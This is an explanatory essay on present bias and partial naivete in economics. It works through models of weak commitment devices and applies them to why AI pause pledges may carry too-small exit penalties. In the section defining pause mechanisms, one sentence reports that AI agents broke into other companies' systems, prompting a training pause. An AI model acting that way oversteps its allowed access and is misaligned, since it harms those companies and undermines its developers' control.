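# Partial naivete about present bias, and AI pause commitments that are too easy to escape

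## Present bias, commitment and the question of an AI pause

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, beyond the ordinary discounting of the future. It leads people to make a plan and then reverse it when the time comes to act. People who know they have this tendency can guard against it with a commitment, such as a savings account that locks money away until a set date. How strong a commitment they choose depends on how reluctant they expect to be to follow the plan later. Economists call it partial naivete when people expect some reluctance, but less than they will actually feel.

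Promises to stop or slow AI development may run into the same difficulty. A developer or a legislature can promise today to halt work on advanced systems if a certain danger appears, but most of the losses from halting will come only when the danger does. If those who make the promise foresee only part of their later reluctance, they may make the promise too weak to hold them. Research on partial naivete mostly concerns individuals who save, exercise or work to deadlines, so it can suggest whether AI commitments have this problem but can't settle the question.

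### How a plan reverses

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would prefer the seven hours, but that most people given the same choice on April 1 would put the work off and accept the extra hour.

Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal. In the standard economic model, each period of delay multiplies the value of a future experience by the same factor, δ (delta). The relative value of two dates is then the same whenever someone considers them. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second factor, β (beta), which marks down everything later than now:

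U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here U is the total value of a plan as the person sees it today, u₀ is the pleasure or displeasure they experience now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the pleasure or displeasure they experience in later periods. β applies once to the whole future and does not compound. A β of 1 means no present bias, and a lower β means stronger present bias. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) reports that estimates typically put δ close to 1 and β well below 1.

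A person with β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1 faces a task that takes 9 units of effort on the day and brings a benefit of 10 some time later. A week beforehand, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the person multiplies both by β. The task is worth 0.8 × (10 − 9) = 0.8, and the person plans to do it. On the day, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future. The task is now worth (0.8 × 10) − 9 = −1, so the person skips it.

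According to Ericson and Laibson's general condition, a person reverses a plan with an immediate cost c and a delayed benefit b whenever b > c > βb. In the example, present bias changes the decision only when the cost is between 8 and 10. The person would do a task with a cost of 7 despite the bias, and would never plan one with a cost of 11. The range of costs that cause a reversal widens as β falls.

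In a later review, *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show why a high constant discount rate does not explain impatience as well as present bias does. Someone who cared 1 percent more about today than tomorrow, and discounted at that constant rate, would give an experience one year away a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026. They would care nearly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, and nobody does. A separate factor for the present allows noticeable impatience over days without implying absurd impatience over years.

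The idea predates the formula. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who was free to reconsider a plan would keep to it, even if everything turned out as they had expected. He showed that people can count on doing so only if they discount the future at a constant rate. The condition that everything turns out as expected is important, since a person who drops a plan because they have learned something new may still be consistent.

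The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the β formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of later generations. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson applied it to conflicts within a single person. He called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" two years later.

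### What people know about their own bias

The formula describes how people choose, but not what they expect of themselves. Laibson assumed that consumers foresee their own reversals, while some earlier work had assumed that they do not. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two assumptions in *Doing It Now or Later*. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 2000), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2001, then gave the first formal model of partial naivete, in which people only partly foresee their reversals.

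The model uses a second number, β̂ (beta-hat), for the β a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person predicts their bias correctly, so β̂ = β. A naive person expects no bias at all, so β̂ = 1. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, so they know they are biased but underestimate how much.

The table applies these definitions to the task above. All four people have an actual β of 0.8, so doing the task will be worth −1 to each of them on the day, and they differ only in what they predict.

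| Type | β̂ | Predicted value of doing the task on the day | Expects to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.80 | −1.0 | No |
| Partially naive | 0.85 | −0.5 | No |
| Partially naive | 0.95 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Naive | 1.00 | +1.0 | Yes |

The person with a β̂ of 0.95 admits to some present bias but sees no need to do anything about it, because they expect to do the task anyway. The person with a β̂ of 0.85 expects to fail and may look for help. But they predict only half of the reluctance they will feel, so a penalty just large enough to overcome that half will be too small.

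Small errors of this kind can have large effects when the burden of acting is immediate. A naive person who puts off a task today believes they will do it tomorrow, and tomorrow they believe the same. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that even a very slight present bias can do severe harm to a naive person, while the same bias does little harm to a sophisticated one. Their later paper extends the result to partial naivete. In any particular situation, a person procrastinates severely only if their naivete exceeds some threshold, but for every degree of naivete, however small, there are situations in which it exceeds that threshold.

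High stakes don't reliably prevent procrastination. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a person who has several tasks to choose from plans to do the one with the greatest long-run benefit, but puts it off if the immediate effort outweighs what they would lose by a brief delay. A more important goal can therefore prompt a more ambitious plan, which takes more immediate effort and which the person keeps postponing. This happens only when the person is present-biased, is naive about that bias and has a choice of tasks, and even then greater importance sometimes reduces delay.

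The model also depends on people not fully learning from experience. O'Donoghue and Rabin allow that people may come to recognise a general weakness, as long as they keep underestimating it in each case. If people did learn their true β, they would become sophisticated, and making commitments that are too weak would be a temporary mistake.

### Commitment devices and exit costs

A commitment device is a way for someone to restrict or penalise their own later choices so that they keep to a plan. Strotz opened his paper with the lines in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He distinguished irrevocable commitments from those that work by "contriving a penalty" for the future self. He also gave an example from his own life. He chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing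 interest.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) places commitment devices on a spectrum from soft to hard. A separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because raiding it causes the saver at most some discomfort. An account is harder if the saver forfeits interest by missing an instalment. The hardest devices remove the tempting option altogether.

Commitments along the spectrum differ in their exit cost, which is the money, time, reputational damage or legal trouble involved in abandoning them. The exit cost in practice may differ from the one on paper. Laibson points out that American courts will generally enforce a contract term that compensates the other party for a loss, but not one that exists only to deter a breach. A person who signs a contract to pay a large sum if they fail to save may therefore find that it can't be enforced.

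Economists treat demand for a commitment device as evidence that a person is at least partly sophisticated about their present bias. A person without the bias has no use for fewer options, and a fully naive person expects to behave well and so sees no need for the device. Crawford (2014) observes in *Now or Later?* that even partial naivete implies some willingness to pay for commitment, but this holds only where the person predicts a reversal. The third person in the table doesn't predict one, and so would pay nothing to secure the task in question.

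An apparent commitment is also not always a sign that someone is sophisticated, meaning aware of their own present bias, as O'Donoghue and Rabin warn in their 2015 review. Someone who buys snacks in small, expensive packets may be rationing themselves, or may wrongly believe each time that they won't want many. People who hold assets that are hard to sell may simply want the higher return.

A commitment device that is too weak can leave its owner worse off than having none. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If walking turns out to be worth more than $1,000 to her, she will walk and lose the money too. The contract can also harm her by keeping her running, because she may have signed it without remembering how much running hurts. In that case, she would have been right to drop the plan.

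Flexibility is valuable because circumstances may justify changing a plan. Strotz was surprised that people do not commit themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. People who choose a commitment with a small penalty for quitting may therefore have misjudged their own resolve, or they may have soundly judged that the plan might need to change.

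### From personal commitments to an AI pause

An AI pause mechanism is a rule, pledge or law under which the training or deployment of advanced AI stops or slows when a stated condition holds, such as a serious accident or the discovery of a dangerous ability in testing. The condition must be fixed beforehand, so a developer's decision to stop on the spur of the moment doesn't count. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company had to pause its model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

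The drawbacks of halting a training run come sooner than the benefits and are easier to see. The developer gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and the public waits longer for whatever the new system would have offered. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make the systems safer. By "pacing" he means slowing progress to allow time for safety work, not halting training.

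Pacing was under active discussion as a policy in late 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at these companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on a pacing framework. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation.

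A pause thus has the same timing as the task that costs 9 now and brings 10 later. Even a heavily biased decision-maker would stop if the benefit far exceeded the cost, because the cost would then be below βb. Short postponements are the greater risk. A decision-maker who can always wait another week compares the cost of stopping today with the danger of one more week, and that danger may look small every time.

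This analysis treats a company or a legislature as if it were one person, which the mathematics permits. Strotz wrote that his decision-maker might be a firm or an individual, and he compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take charge of an estate one after another. Phelps and Pollak were writing about whole generations. But being able to describe a government with the formula is not evidence that any government has a β below 1, let alone a β̂ above its β. Ericson and Laibson define the β model in terms of pleasures and pains that one person experiences, and a legislature has none of its own, so present bias in a government is an analogy that needs separate evidence.

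A pause can also be broken for reasons that don't involve a mistaken forecast of one's own resolve. A new government may never have shared the aims of the one that made the promise. The facts may have changed. A developer may carry on because its rivals do. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, in which each company would accept a slowdown but fears being the only one to slow down.

Bryan and colleagues and Ericson and Laibson both exclude from "commitment" any arrangement that people make to influence others, such as a general burning a bridge behind her own army to show the enemy that it will not retreat. Pause pledges are often meant to influence customers, regulators or competitors. A developer might choose a pledge that is easy to escape because it fully foresees its later reluctance and wants to be able to back out. That pledge would look the same to outsiders as one from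 a developer that sincerely overrated its resolve. A researcher would need to know what the people who made the pledge expected of themselves, as well as what they later did, to tell the two apart.

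## How underestimating one's own bias makes a commitment too weak

An AI pause will be too easy to leave if the people who write it underestimate how reluctant decision-makers will later be to keep it. The β model can show how much too easy, but only if we assume that those decision-makers are present-biased.

### The shortfall in the simplest case

This example illustrates the β model and is not an estimate for any real pause. Lifting the pause would bring an immediate gain, g, such as revenue or a lead over competitors, and a delayed harm, h, such as the damage from a serious accident. The harm is greater than the gain, so people who compare the two in advance want the pause to hold.

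When the time comes to decide, the gain counts in full and the harm only as βh. Anyone who lifts the pause must also pay an exit cost, K, straight away. They will therefore keep the pause only if

K ≥ g − βh

The right-hand side is the minimum effective penalty. The planner wants an exit cost no higher than this, because a higher one would be a needless burden if the pause later turned out to be a mistake. But the planner predicts a present bias of β̂ instead of β, and so chooses K = g − β̂h. The exit cost falls short of what is needed by

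(g − βh) − (g − β̂h) = (β̂ − β)h

Suppose lifting a pause brings an immediate gain of 90 and a delayed harm of 100. The planner expects the later decision-maker to weight the harm by β̂ = 0.84, counting it as 84, and so sets an exit cost of 6 to cover the difference. The decision-maker actually weights the harm by β = 0.55, counting it as 55, and lifts the pause because only an exit cost of at least 35 would have stopped them. These values of β and β̂ come from estimates for individual people, not for governments or AI developers.

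If the gain is 70, the planner thinks the pause will hold without any exit cost, because they still expect the decision-maker to count the harm as 84. The decision-maker will actually count it as 55, so the pause needs an exit cost of 15. The planner makes this mistake whenever the gain is above 55 but below 84.

For a given error about β, the shortfall depends on the size of the delayed harm. If both the gain and the harm double, to 180 and 200, the planner sets an exit cost of 12 when 70 is needed, and the shortfall grows from 29 to 58. A planner who raises the exit cost in proportion to the stakes will still set it at only about a sixth of what is needed.

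An exit cost that fails to prevent exit adds to the loss, like the $1,000 that the runner Rachel forfeits by walking. Lifting the pause causes a long-run loss of 10 (the harm of 100 minus the gain of 90), and the exit cost of 6 raises the total to 16. This assumes that the exit cost is a real loss and not a payment to someone else. If a developer pays a fine to a government, the developer loses the money, but society as a whole still has it.

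If a developer pays the fine for ending a pause only after years of litigation, a present-biased decision-maker discounts the fine by β too. In the example, a delayed fine would have to be 35 ÷ 0.55, or about 64, to keep the pause in place, but the planner would set it at 6 ÷ 0.84, or about 7.

### When there may be good reasons to break the commitment

Because the example leaves out the value of flexibility, the planner has little reason to avoid an enormous exit cost. *Commitment vs Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the trade-off savers face between flexibility and protection from temptation.

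*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) adds partial naivete to the trade-off. John developed the model to help explain why many people in a savings experiment in the Philippines chose commitments and then broke them.

The saver in the model earns 1 in each of two periods and wants to buy an item whose price, p, is more than one period's income. The item's benefit, b, is greater than its price. To afford it in the second period, the saver must put aside p − 1 in the first. In each period, a shock such as illness or job loss wipes out the saver's income with probability λ (lambda), and the saver then can't buy the item.

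Before the first period, the saver can sign a contract to pay a penalty, D, if they fail to put the money aside. They must pay even if a shock has made saving impossible. If no shock occurs in the first period, they will save as long as D is at least

D_min = (p − 1) − β[λ(p − 1) + (1 − λ)(b − 1)]

The first term is the spending that the saver gives up now. The square brackets contain the average benefit in the next period. If a shock hits in that period, the saver lives on the savings of p − 1. Otherwise they buy the item and enjoy b instead of the 1 they would have spent anyway. Like g − βh, the formula takes the immediate gain from breaking the plan and subtracts the delayed loss, discounted by β.

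A penalty that would work may still not be worth accepting. The saver signs only if

λD ≤ (1 − λ)²(b − p)

The left-hand side is the expected cost of paying the penalty because of a shock in the first period. The right-hand side is the expected gain from the plan, which is the item's net benefit times the probability that neither period has a shock.

Suppose p is 1.5, b is 1.6 and λ is 0.4. Saving costs 0.5 now and brings an average benefit of 0.56 later, so people save without help if their β is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.56, or 0.893. The expected gain from a successful plan is 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036. The highest penalty worth accepting is therefore 0.036 ÷ 0.4, or 0.09.

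Someone with an actual β of 0.6 needs a penalty of 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.56) = 0.164. The table shows what happens to five such people who differ only in how much present bias they predict, assuming no shock occurs in the first period.

| Predicted β̂ | Penalty they think they need | Decision about the contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (sophisticated) | 0.164 | Decline it as too costly | No savings, no penalty |
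| 0.70 | 0.108 | Decline it as too costly | No savings, no penalty |
| 0.75 | 0.080 | Accept | No savings, lose 0.080 |
| 0.80 | 0.052 | Accept | No savings, lose 0.052 |
| 1.00 (naive) | None | See no need for it | No savings, no penalty |

None of the five people saves, but only those who accept a contract lose money. The person with a β̂ of 0.8 accepts because a penalty of 0.052 seems sufficient and affordable. The sophisticated person declines, knowing that the penalty would have to be three times as large to work.

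John proves that partially naive people who choose a commitment always set the penalty below the effective minimum, so they default even without a shock. They commit only if their β̂ is in a middle range, from 0.732 to 0.893 in this example. People below this range think an effective penalty is too expensive, and people above it expect to save without one.

Naivete therefore always lowers the strength of the commitment that a person thinks necessary, but it can either raise or lower the chance that they commit at all. In the example, a person with β̂ = 0.6 declines the commitment because they think it is too weak to hold them, a person with β̂ = 0.8 accepts it, and a person with β̂ = 1 declines it because they think they don't need it.

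The shock in the model can represent any good reason to abandon the plan. For an AI pause, it might be a discovery that the danger is much smaller than researchers feared. If legislatures behave like John's savers, one that accurately foresaw its reluctance to follow through might judge an effective penalty too risky and pass no law, while one that underestimated that reluctance might pass a weak law.

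This trade-off arises because the penalty applies even when there is a good reason to default. John assumes that the contract can't make exceptions for shocks, perhaps because nobody else can observe them or because savers would have an incentive to invent them. If an independent body could reliably tell a justified end to a pause from an unjustified one, lawmakers could exempt the justified cases and set a much higher penalty for the rest.

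A bank or regulator might instead try to prevent weak commitments by requiring a minimum penalty. In John's model, this can help or harm. With a minimum of 0.08, the person in the table with a β̂ of 0.8 would still accept, since 0.08 is below 0.09, and would lose 0.08 instead of 0.052. A minimum of 0.1 would lead them to decline and avoid the loss.

A minimum penalty can also make a plan succeed. Someone with an actual β of 0.75 who predicts 0.85 would choose a penalty of 0.024, although they need 0.08. If the bank required at least 0.085, they would accept it and save. But the same rule would harm a sophisticated person who needed a penalty of only 0.05, because they could lose more than necessary after a shock.

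### Commitments that leave no choice about strength

John's savers choose how large a penalty to face. Other commitments remove the option of delay altogether, and partial naivete has a simpler effect on these. Laibson's *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015) describes a person who has one task to do and loses an amount L for every day it remains undone. The task takes more effort on days when the person is busy. They can commit in advance to doing it on the first day, but that may turn out to be a busy day.

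The commitment is worthwhile only if L is neither too small nor too large. If the average cost of the effort is μ (mu), and the cost on any one day is equally likely to fall anywhere within r of that average, a sophisticated person wants the deadline when

(r − (1 − β)μ) / (2 − β) < L < (r + (1 − β)μ) / β

When L is below this range, delay does little harm, so the person prefers to wait for a convenient day even though they know they will wait too long. The deadline is redundant when L is above the range, because delay does so much harm that they will do the task on the first day anyway. A partially naive person makes the same calculation with β̂ in place of β.

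Laibson sets β at 0.7, which is typical of published estimates, and the average effort cost at $20, roughly the value of an hour of a worker's time. If the cost varies by up to $20 either way, a sophisticated person wants a deadline when the daily loss is between about $10.80 and $37.10. For a person whose predicted β (β̂) is 0.85, the range is less than half as wide, from about $14.80 to $27.10. For a fully naive person, both limits are $20, so the range disappears.

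The range shrinks from both ends because a partially naive person trusts their future self too much. If the daily loss is $12, they think they will use their freedom to wait for a good day, and overlook how often they will just put the task off. If the loss is $30, they think they will do the task on the first day even without a deadline.

Laibson's main example is an employee who loses $5 a day by putting off joining a pension plan with employer contributions. With the same variation in effort, $5 is below both ranges, so even a sophisticated employee prefers not to commit. Low demand for commitment therefore doesn't prove that someone is naive.

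A small charge for setting up the commitment nearly eliminates the demand for it. If arranging the deadline costs $5 in time and money, a sophisticated person will pay only if the effort hardly varies, or if it varies by at least $159.70 either way. The second condition is implausible for a task that costs $20 on average, because it means that on some days the person would pay almost $140 to do it.

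With a β̂ of 0.85, the required variation rises to $828.40. Demand for commitment at low levels of variation also vanishes once the set-up price reaches $3.53, because a person with this β̂ expects procrastination to cost them at most $3.53 when the effort is always $20. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.7 expects it to cost up to $8.57.

These amounts apply to a small household task, and Laibson stresses that the perceived benefits of commitment will vary by setting. An AI pause would have much higher stakes and much higher negotiation and monitoring costs. But a planner would still make the same comparison, and a partially naive one would see all of the set-up costs and only some of the benefit.

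Partial naivete can only reduce the demand for commitment in Laibson's model, but in John's model it can also increase that demand. The models differ in what a person gives up by committing. Someone who accepts a binding deadline gives up the same flexibility whatever they believe about themselves. Someone who chooses a penalty and underestimates their bias thinks a small one will be enough, so the commitment looks less burdensome than it is. By the same reasoning, partially naive lawmakers might reject a strict ban on some kind of AI training but welcome a pause with a modest fine.

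### Why a small error can cause a large loss

A planner who is nearly right about their own bias can do much worse than one who is exactly right. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009) found this in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, which studies people who want to avoid a harmful product and can make it harder for themselves to give in. One example is a gambler who can ask casinos to refuse her entry. If she excludes herself from more casinos, she must travel further to gamble, but the exclusions take more trouble to arrange.

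A person who knows their true β sets a penalty just large enough to keep them from giving in. Anyone who overestimates β, even slightly, sets a penalty that is too small, so they give in and incur it. Among these people, those whose estimates are closest to the truth lose the most, because they set the largest penalties and still incur them.

The pause example with a gain of 90, a harm of 100 and an actual β of 0.55 has the same property. The table shows the loss as the planner sees it in advance, when the gain and the harm count equally. This loss includes the exit cost if the later decision-maker pays it.

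| Predicted β̂ | Exit cost chosen | Does the pause hold? | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | No | 10 |
| 0.84 | 6 | No | 16 |
| 0.60 | 30 | No | 40 |
| 0.56 | 34 | No | 44 |
| 0.55 | 35 | Yes | 0 |

The outcome changes suddenly in the last row because the planner and the later decision-maker disagree. With an exit cost of 35, the decision-maker is indifferent between keeping the pause and lifting it, so lowering the exit cost by 1 is enough to change their decision. For the planner, that change turns a success into a loss of 44. If the two agreed about what to do, the decision would change only where it made little difference to either of them.

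Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that teaching people about their taste for immediate gratification can make them worse off, if it leads them to try harder but still not hard enough. Excessive pessimism does less harm in their model. A person who slightly underestimates β puts more effort than necessary into self-control but achieves it. Someone extremely pessimistic, however, may decide that self-control takes too much effort and give up.

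In John's model, people closer to full naivete are at greatest risk, because those who come near to recognising a strong bias may see that an effective penalty would be too risky and decline it. Heidhues and Kőszegi leave out such risks and assume that effective self-control is always worth its price, so everyone who sees a need for it buys some. Both models define people's welfare by the plans they made in advance. That standard is more doubtful for a pause, since a later government may have as good a claim to decide as an earlier one.

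The sudden jump in losses also depends on the planner being certain of a wrong value. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that people do better if they give enough weight to their true degree of bias. Suppose the planner thinks β might be either 0.84 or 0.55. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the danger turns out not to exist, in which case the later decision-maker will rightly lift the pause and pay the exit cost.

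An exit cost of 35 would hold the pause under either value of β, and its expected cost is 10 percent of 35, or 3.5. An exit cost of 6 has an expected cost of only 0.6 from the same risk, but if β is really 0.55, it also leads to a loss of 16 in the 90 percent of cases where the danger is real. A planner who is unsure of their bias therefore does better with 35, as long as they see at least a 20 percent chance that β is 0.55.

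Limits on the available penalties can also protect people who are nearly right about their own bias. If the only exit penalties available were 20 and 40, a planner with a β̂ of 0.6 would think 30 was necessary and choose 40, which is enough. A planner with a β̂ of 0.84 would choose 20 and still fail. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that nearly sophisticated people often end up with an adequate penalty because they can't set it at the level they believe is just enough.

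Temptation may also be unpleasant even when people resist it. If so, they have a reason to choose a penalty stronger than the minimum, because it makes the forbidden option less tempting. Heidhues and Kőszegi applied partial naivete to a model of this kind and found that people who were nearly right about how tempted they would be chose penalties that worked. An AI pause might gain a similar safety margin if lawmakers had another reason to make the penalty severe, such as deterring foreign developers.

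Weak penalties are much less harmful when behaviour can vary by degrees. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018), a worker chooses a level of effort, e, which lowers utility by e²/2 immediately and raises it by e later. When planning ahead, the worker wants e to be 1, but on the day chooses only β.

Suppose this worker also agrees to pay an immediate penalty proportional to how far their effort falls short of 1. With a β of 0.55, a penalty rate of 0.45 would produce the full effort. A worker who predicts a β̂ of 0.84 chooses a rate of only 0.16, but this still raises their effort from 0.55 to 0.71. Even after paying the penalty on the remaining shortfall, they are better off than without the commitment. In this example, this holds however much they underestimate their bias, as long as they set some penalty.

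John expects that if penalties rose gradually, partially naive people would still choose penalty rates that are too low, but they would move closer to what they had planned and probably benefit. A rule that charged developers for each unit of computing power above a limit would resemble this case. A pause that either holds or collapses is closer to Heidhues and Kőszegi's case.

Even when choices are gradual, more commitment is not always better. *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents* (Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya, 2020) models middle-aged people who save for retirement and fear that they will spend too much in its early years. Raising the government's penalty for withdrawing long-term savings early benefits people who correctly foresee their bias, but not always those who foresee only part of it. When the penalty is low, partially naive people may even be better off than sophisticated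 ones.

Sophisticated savers in this model can also give their newly retired selves more to spend, so they have less reason to raid the long-term savings. A planner who expects a commitment to fail can therefore sometimes adapt the plan instead of strengthening the penalty.

### Fixed beliefs and enforceable penalties

In the models, people keep the same mistaken belief about their bias. John considers what would happen if people were uncertain about their β but right on average. They would worry that a given penalty might not work, so few of them would commit, and those who did would choose high penalties and rarely default. Low penalties and frequent defaults therefore arise only if people are, on average, too optimistic about their β.

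Experience might correct that optimism. Ali, in *Learning Self-Control* (2011), studied a person who starts out only partly aware of their temptations and learns about them rationally while deciding how strongly to commit. The learning may never be complete, but Ali identified the conditions under which it leads to full sophistication, and used them to justify assuming that present-biased people are sophisticated when they decide how much to spend and save. This is a serious objection to treating partial naivete as permanent, at least for people who make the same kind of decision many times.

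John replies that people may learn about one situation and not another. A saver may know from experience that they can't save unaided, but have no experience of how they would behave under a penalty. This reply is stronger for an AI pause than for saving, because a legislature or a developer may face the decision to lift a pause only a few times, perhaps only once.

A commitment can also be too weak because the planner misjudges something other than β. In John's model, a sophisticated saver sets the penalty at exactly the effective minimum, so a small unforeseen cost, such as the trouble of going to the bank, is enough to make them default. The planner of a pause might likewise predict a β of 0.55 correctly but expect a gain of only 61 from lifting the pause. They would then set the same exit cost of 6 as the partially naive planner, and the pause would fail if the gain turned out to be 90.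 An observer could not tell from the low exit cost alone which mistake the planner had made.

The penalty must also be enforceable. John assumes that savers have to pay it even after a shock has taken their income. Without that assumption, they could promise enormous penalties at no risk, because they would save whenever they could, and when they couldn't save, they couldn't pay the penalty either. John argues that many real penalties meet this condition because they take the form of embarrassment, lost access to future loans or a claim on past savings.

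Penalties for breaking an AI pause may be harder to enforce. If a developer expects a 50% chance of having to pay a fine, and cares only about the average cost, a fine of 70 deters it no more than a certain fine of 35. A planner who expects to enforce every fine will then set one that is too low, even if they predict β correctly. A legislature that breaks its own pause may not face a fine, because it can repeal the penalty together with the pause. The deterrent is then the political consequences of the repeal, which may have little to do with the size of the fine.

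## How far people mispredict their own behaviour

The β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84 in the pause example come from a study of gym members. Other researchers have found larger and smaller errors, and almost none in one group of borrowers.

### Comparing wishes, predictions and actions

To measure β and β̂ separately, researchers need to know what people want to do at a later date, what they predict they will do, and what they do when the date comes.

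Suppose each visit to a gym brings a member a later health benefit worth $10. The trouble of going, measured in dollars, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20 on any day. When planning ahead, the member wants to go whenever the trouble is below $10, which is half of all days. On the day itself, a member with a β of 0.55 counts the benefit as only $5.50, and goes if the trouble is less than that. If their β̂ is 0.84, they expect to go whenever the trouble is below $8.40. Over 28 days, they want to make 14 visits, predict about 12 and make about 8.

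The gap between predicted and actual visits depends on β̂ − β, and the gap between desired and predicted visits depends on 1 − β̂. A sophisticated member would predict 8 visits, and a naive one would predict 14.

Researchers can count gym visits and ask people to predict them, but it is harder to measure how often people want to go. When asked, people may name an ideal that ignores the trouble of going. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) instead inferred it from how much people would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to make 8 visits and to have no present bias should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. Someone who expects to be too reluctant to go should value it more, because it will also get them to the gym more often.

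In the example, a small reward adds visits on days when the trouble is just above $8.40. Each added visit brings a benefit of $10, so the planner gains about $1.60, or (1 − β̂) × 10. A naive member sees no such gain, because they expect to make every worthwhile visit anyway.

The method also requires an estimate of the health benefit. A charge that cancelled the benefit would keep everyone away, whatever their β or β̂. Carrera and colleagues measured how predicted and actual visits rose with the reward, and in effect extended the two trend lines down to where they meet at zero visits. From this, they estimated that members valued the benefit at $9.66 a visit.

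### Why delay alone is not enough evidence

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows why researchers can't simply observe how long people put tasks off, without asking them to predict anything. A person may delay because of present bias, or because the task is more trouble on some days than others and tomorrow may be easier.

In one example, two people each have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, while the other has a β of 0.8 and knows it. The trouble of paying also varies in a slightly different way for each. On any given day, if neither has paid yet, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. If they still haven't paid by the last day, each has about a 73 percent chance of paying then. A rush to pay at the deadline therefore doesn't prove present bias.

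Heidhues and Strack prove more generally that, for people who are either sophisticated or fully naive, any value of β can produce any pattern in which people become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, as long as the task's costs and benefits vary in a suitable way. Researchers usually can't observe that variation, and guessing its form can mislead them badly. In a second example, a person with no present bias has five days to finish a task. A researcher who knows the average and spread of the payoffs, but wrongly assumes they are normally distributed, estimates a β of about 0.82. If the researcher instead assumes an extreme value distribution, another common choice, the estimate falls to about 0.57.

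Richer data can help, such as people's daily answers about how much they would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. Even then, Heidhues and Strack find that five days of answers provide almost no information about β in their example, although 20 days can pin it down if the researcher already knows δ. Anyone trying to infer present bias from a legislature's timing would face the same problem, because lawmakers who act only at a deadline may have had good reason to wait.

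### Predictions about exercise

The best-known evidence from gyms is *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), in which DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three US health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit.

Many of these members had probably expected to go more often, but their choice of contract alone doesn't prove it. Carrera and colleagues point out that a flat fee makes each extra visit free, so people who foresee their own reluctance might choose it as encouragement.

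Acland and Levy (2013), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, asked people directly to predict their own gym attendance. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they had never gone to a gym regularly, and analysed results for 111 of them. They offered about half the group $100 to go twice a week for four weeks, to see whether this would create a habit. Before and after that month, all participants predicted how often they would go in certain later weeks. Participants also put a value on coupons that would pay between $1 and $7 per visit.

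Before the month, both groups predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make, and afterwards they still predicted 2 to 4 times as many. Acland and Levy used the coupon valuations to estimate that β̂ lay two-thirds of the way from β to 1. They didn't estimate β itself, but if it were 0.7, a typical figure in other studies, β̂ would be 0.9.

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 existing members of a fitness centre in the Midwestern United States. The members had averaged 6.9 visits over the previous four weeks, so unlike people who have never used a gym regularly, they had recent experience on which to base a prediction. They still predicted an average of 11.5 visits over the next four weeks without a reward. Members who received no reward averaged 7.2.

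With a reward of $7 a visit, members predicted 17.7 visits and made 13.3. They predicted almost exactly how many visits the reward would add, about six, but overestimated how often they would go without it.

The members also showed some awareness of their bias. They put a value of $1.78 on each extra visit that a reward would prompt, on top of the money they expected to earn. Carrera and colleagues combined these results to estimate a β of 0.55 and a β̂ of 0.84. On average, the members foresaw 0.16 of a total bias of 0.45, or about 36 percent.

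These averages are more reliable than the figures for any one person. A third of the individual valuations implied that the member wanted to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues think these valuations were more likely to reflect mistakes in valuing the rewards or predicting visits than a real preference.

### Predictions about unpleasant work

Researchers can control the effort required in an experiment more closely than the effort of going to a gym. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks to choose how many dull transcription tasks they would do at various wages. Participants sometimes chose for the same day and sometimes for a later date. They also predicted how many tasks they would choose when the work was immediate.

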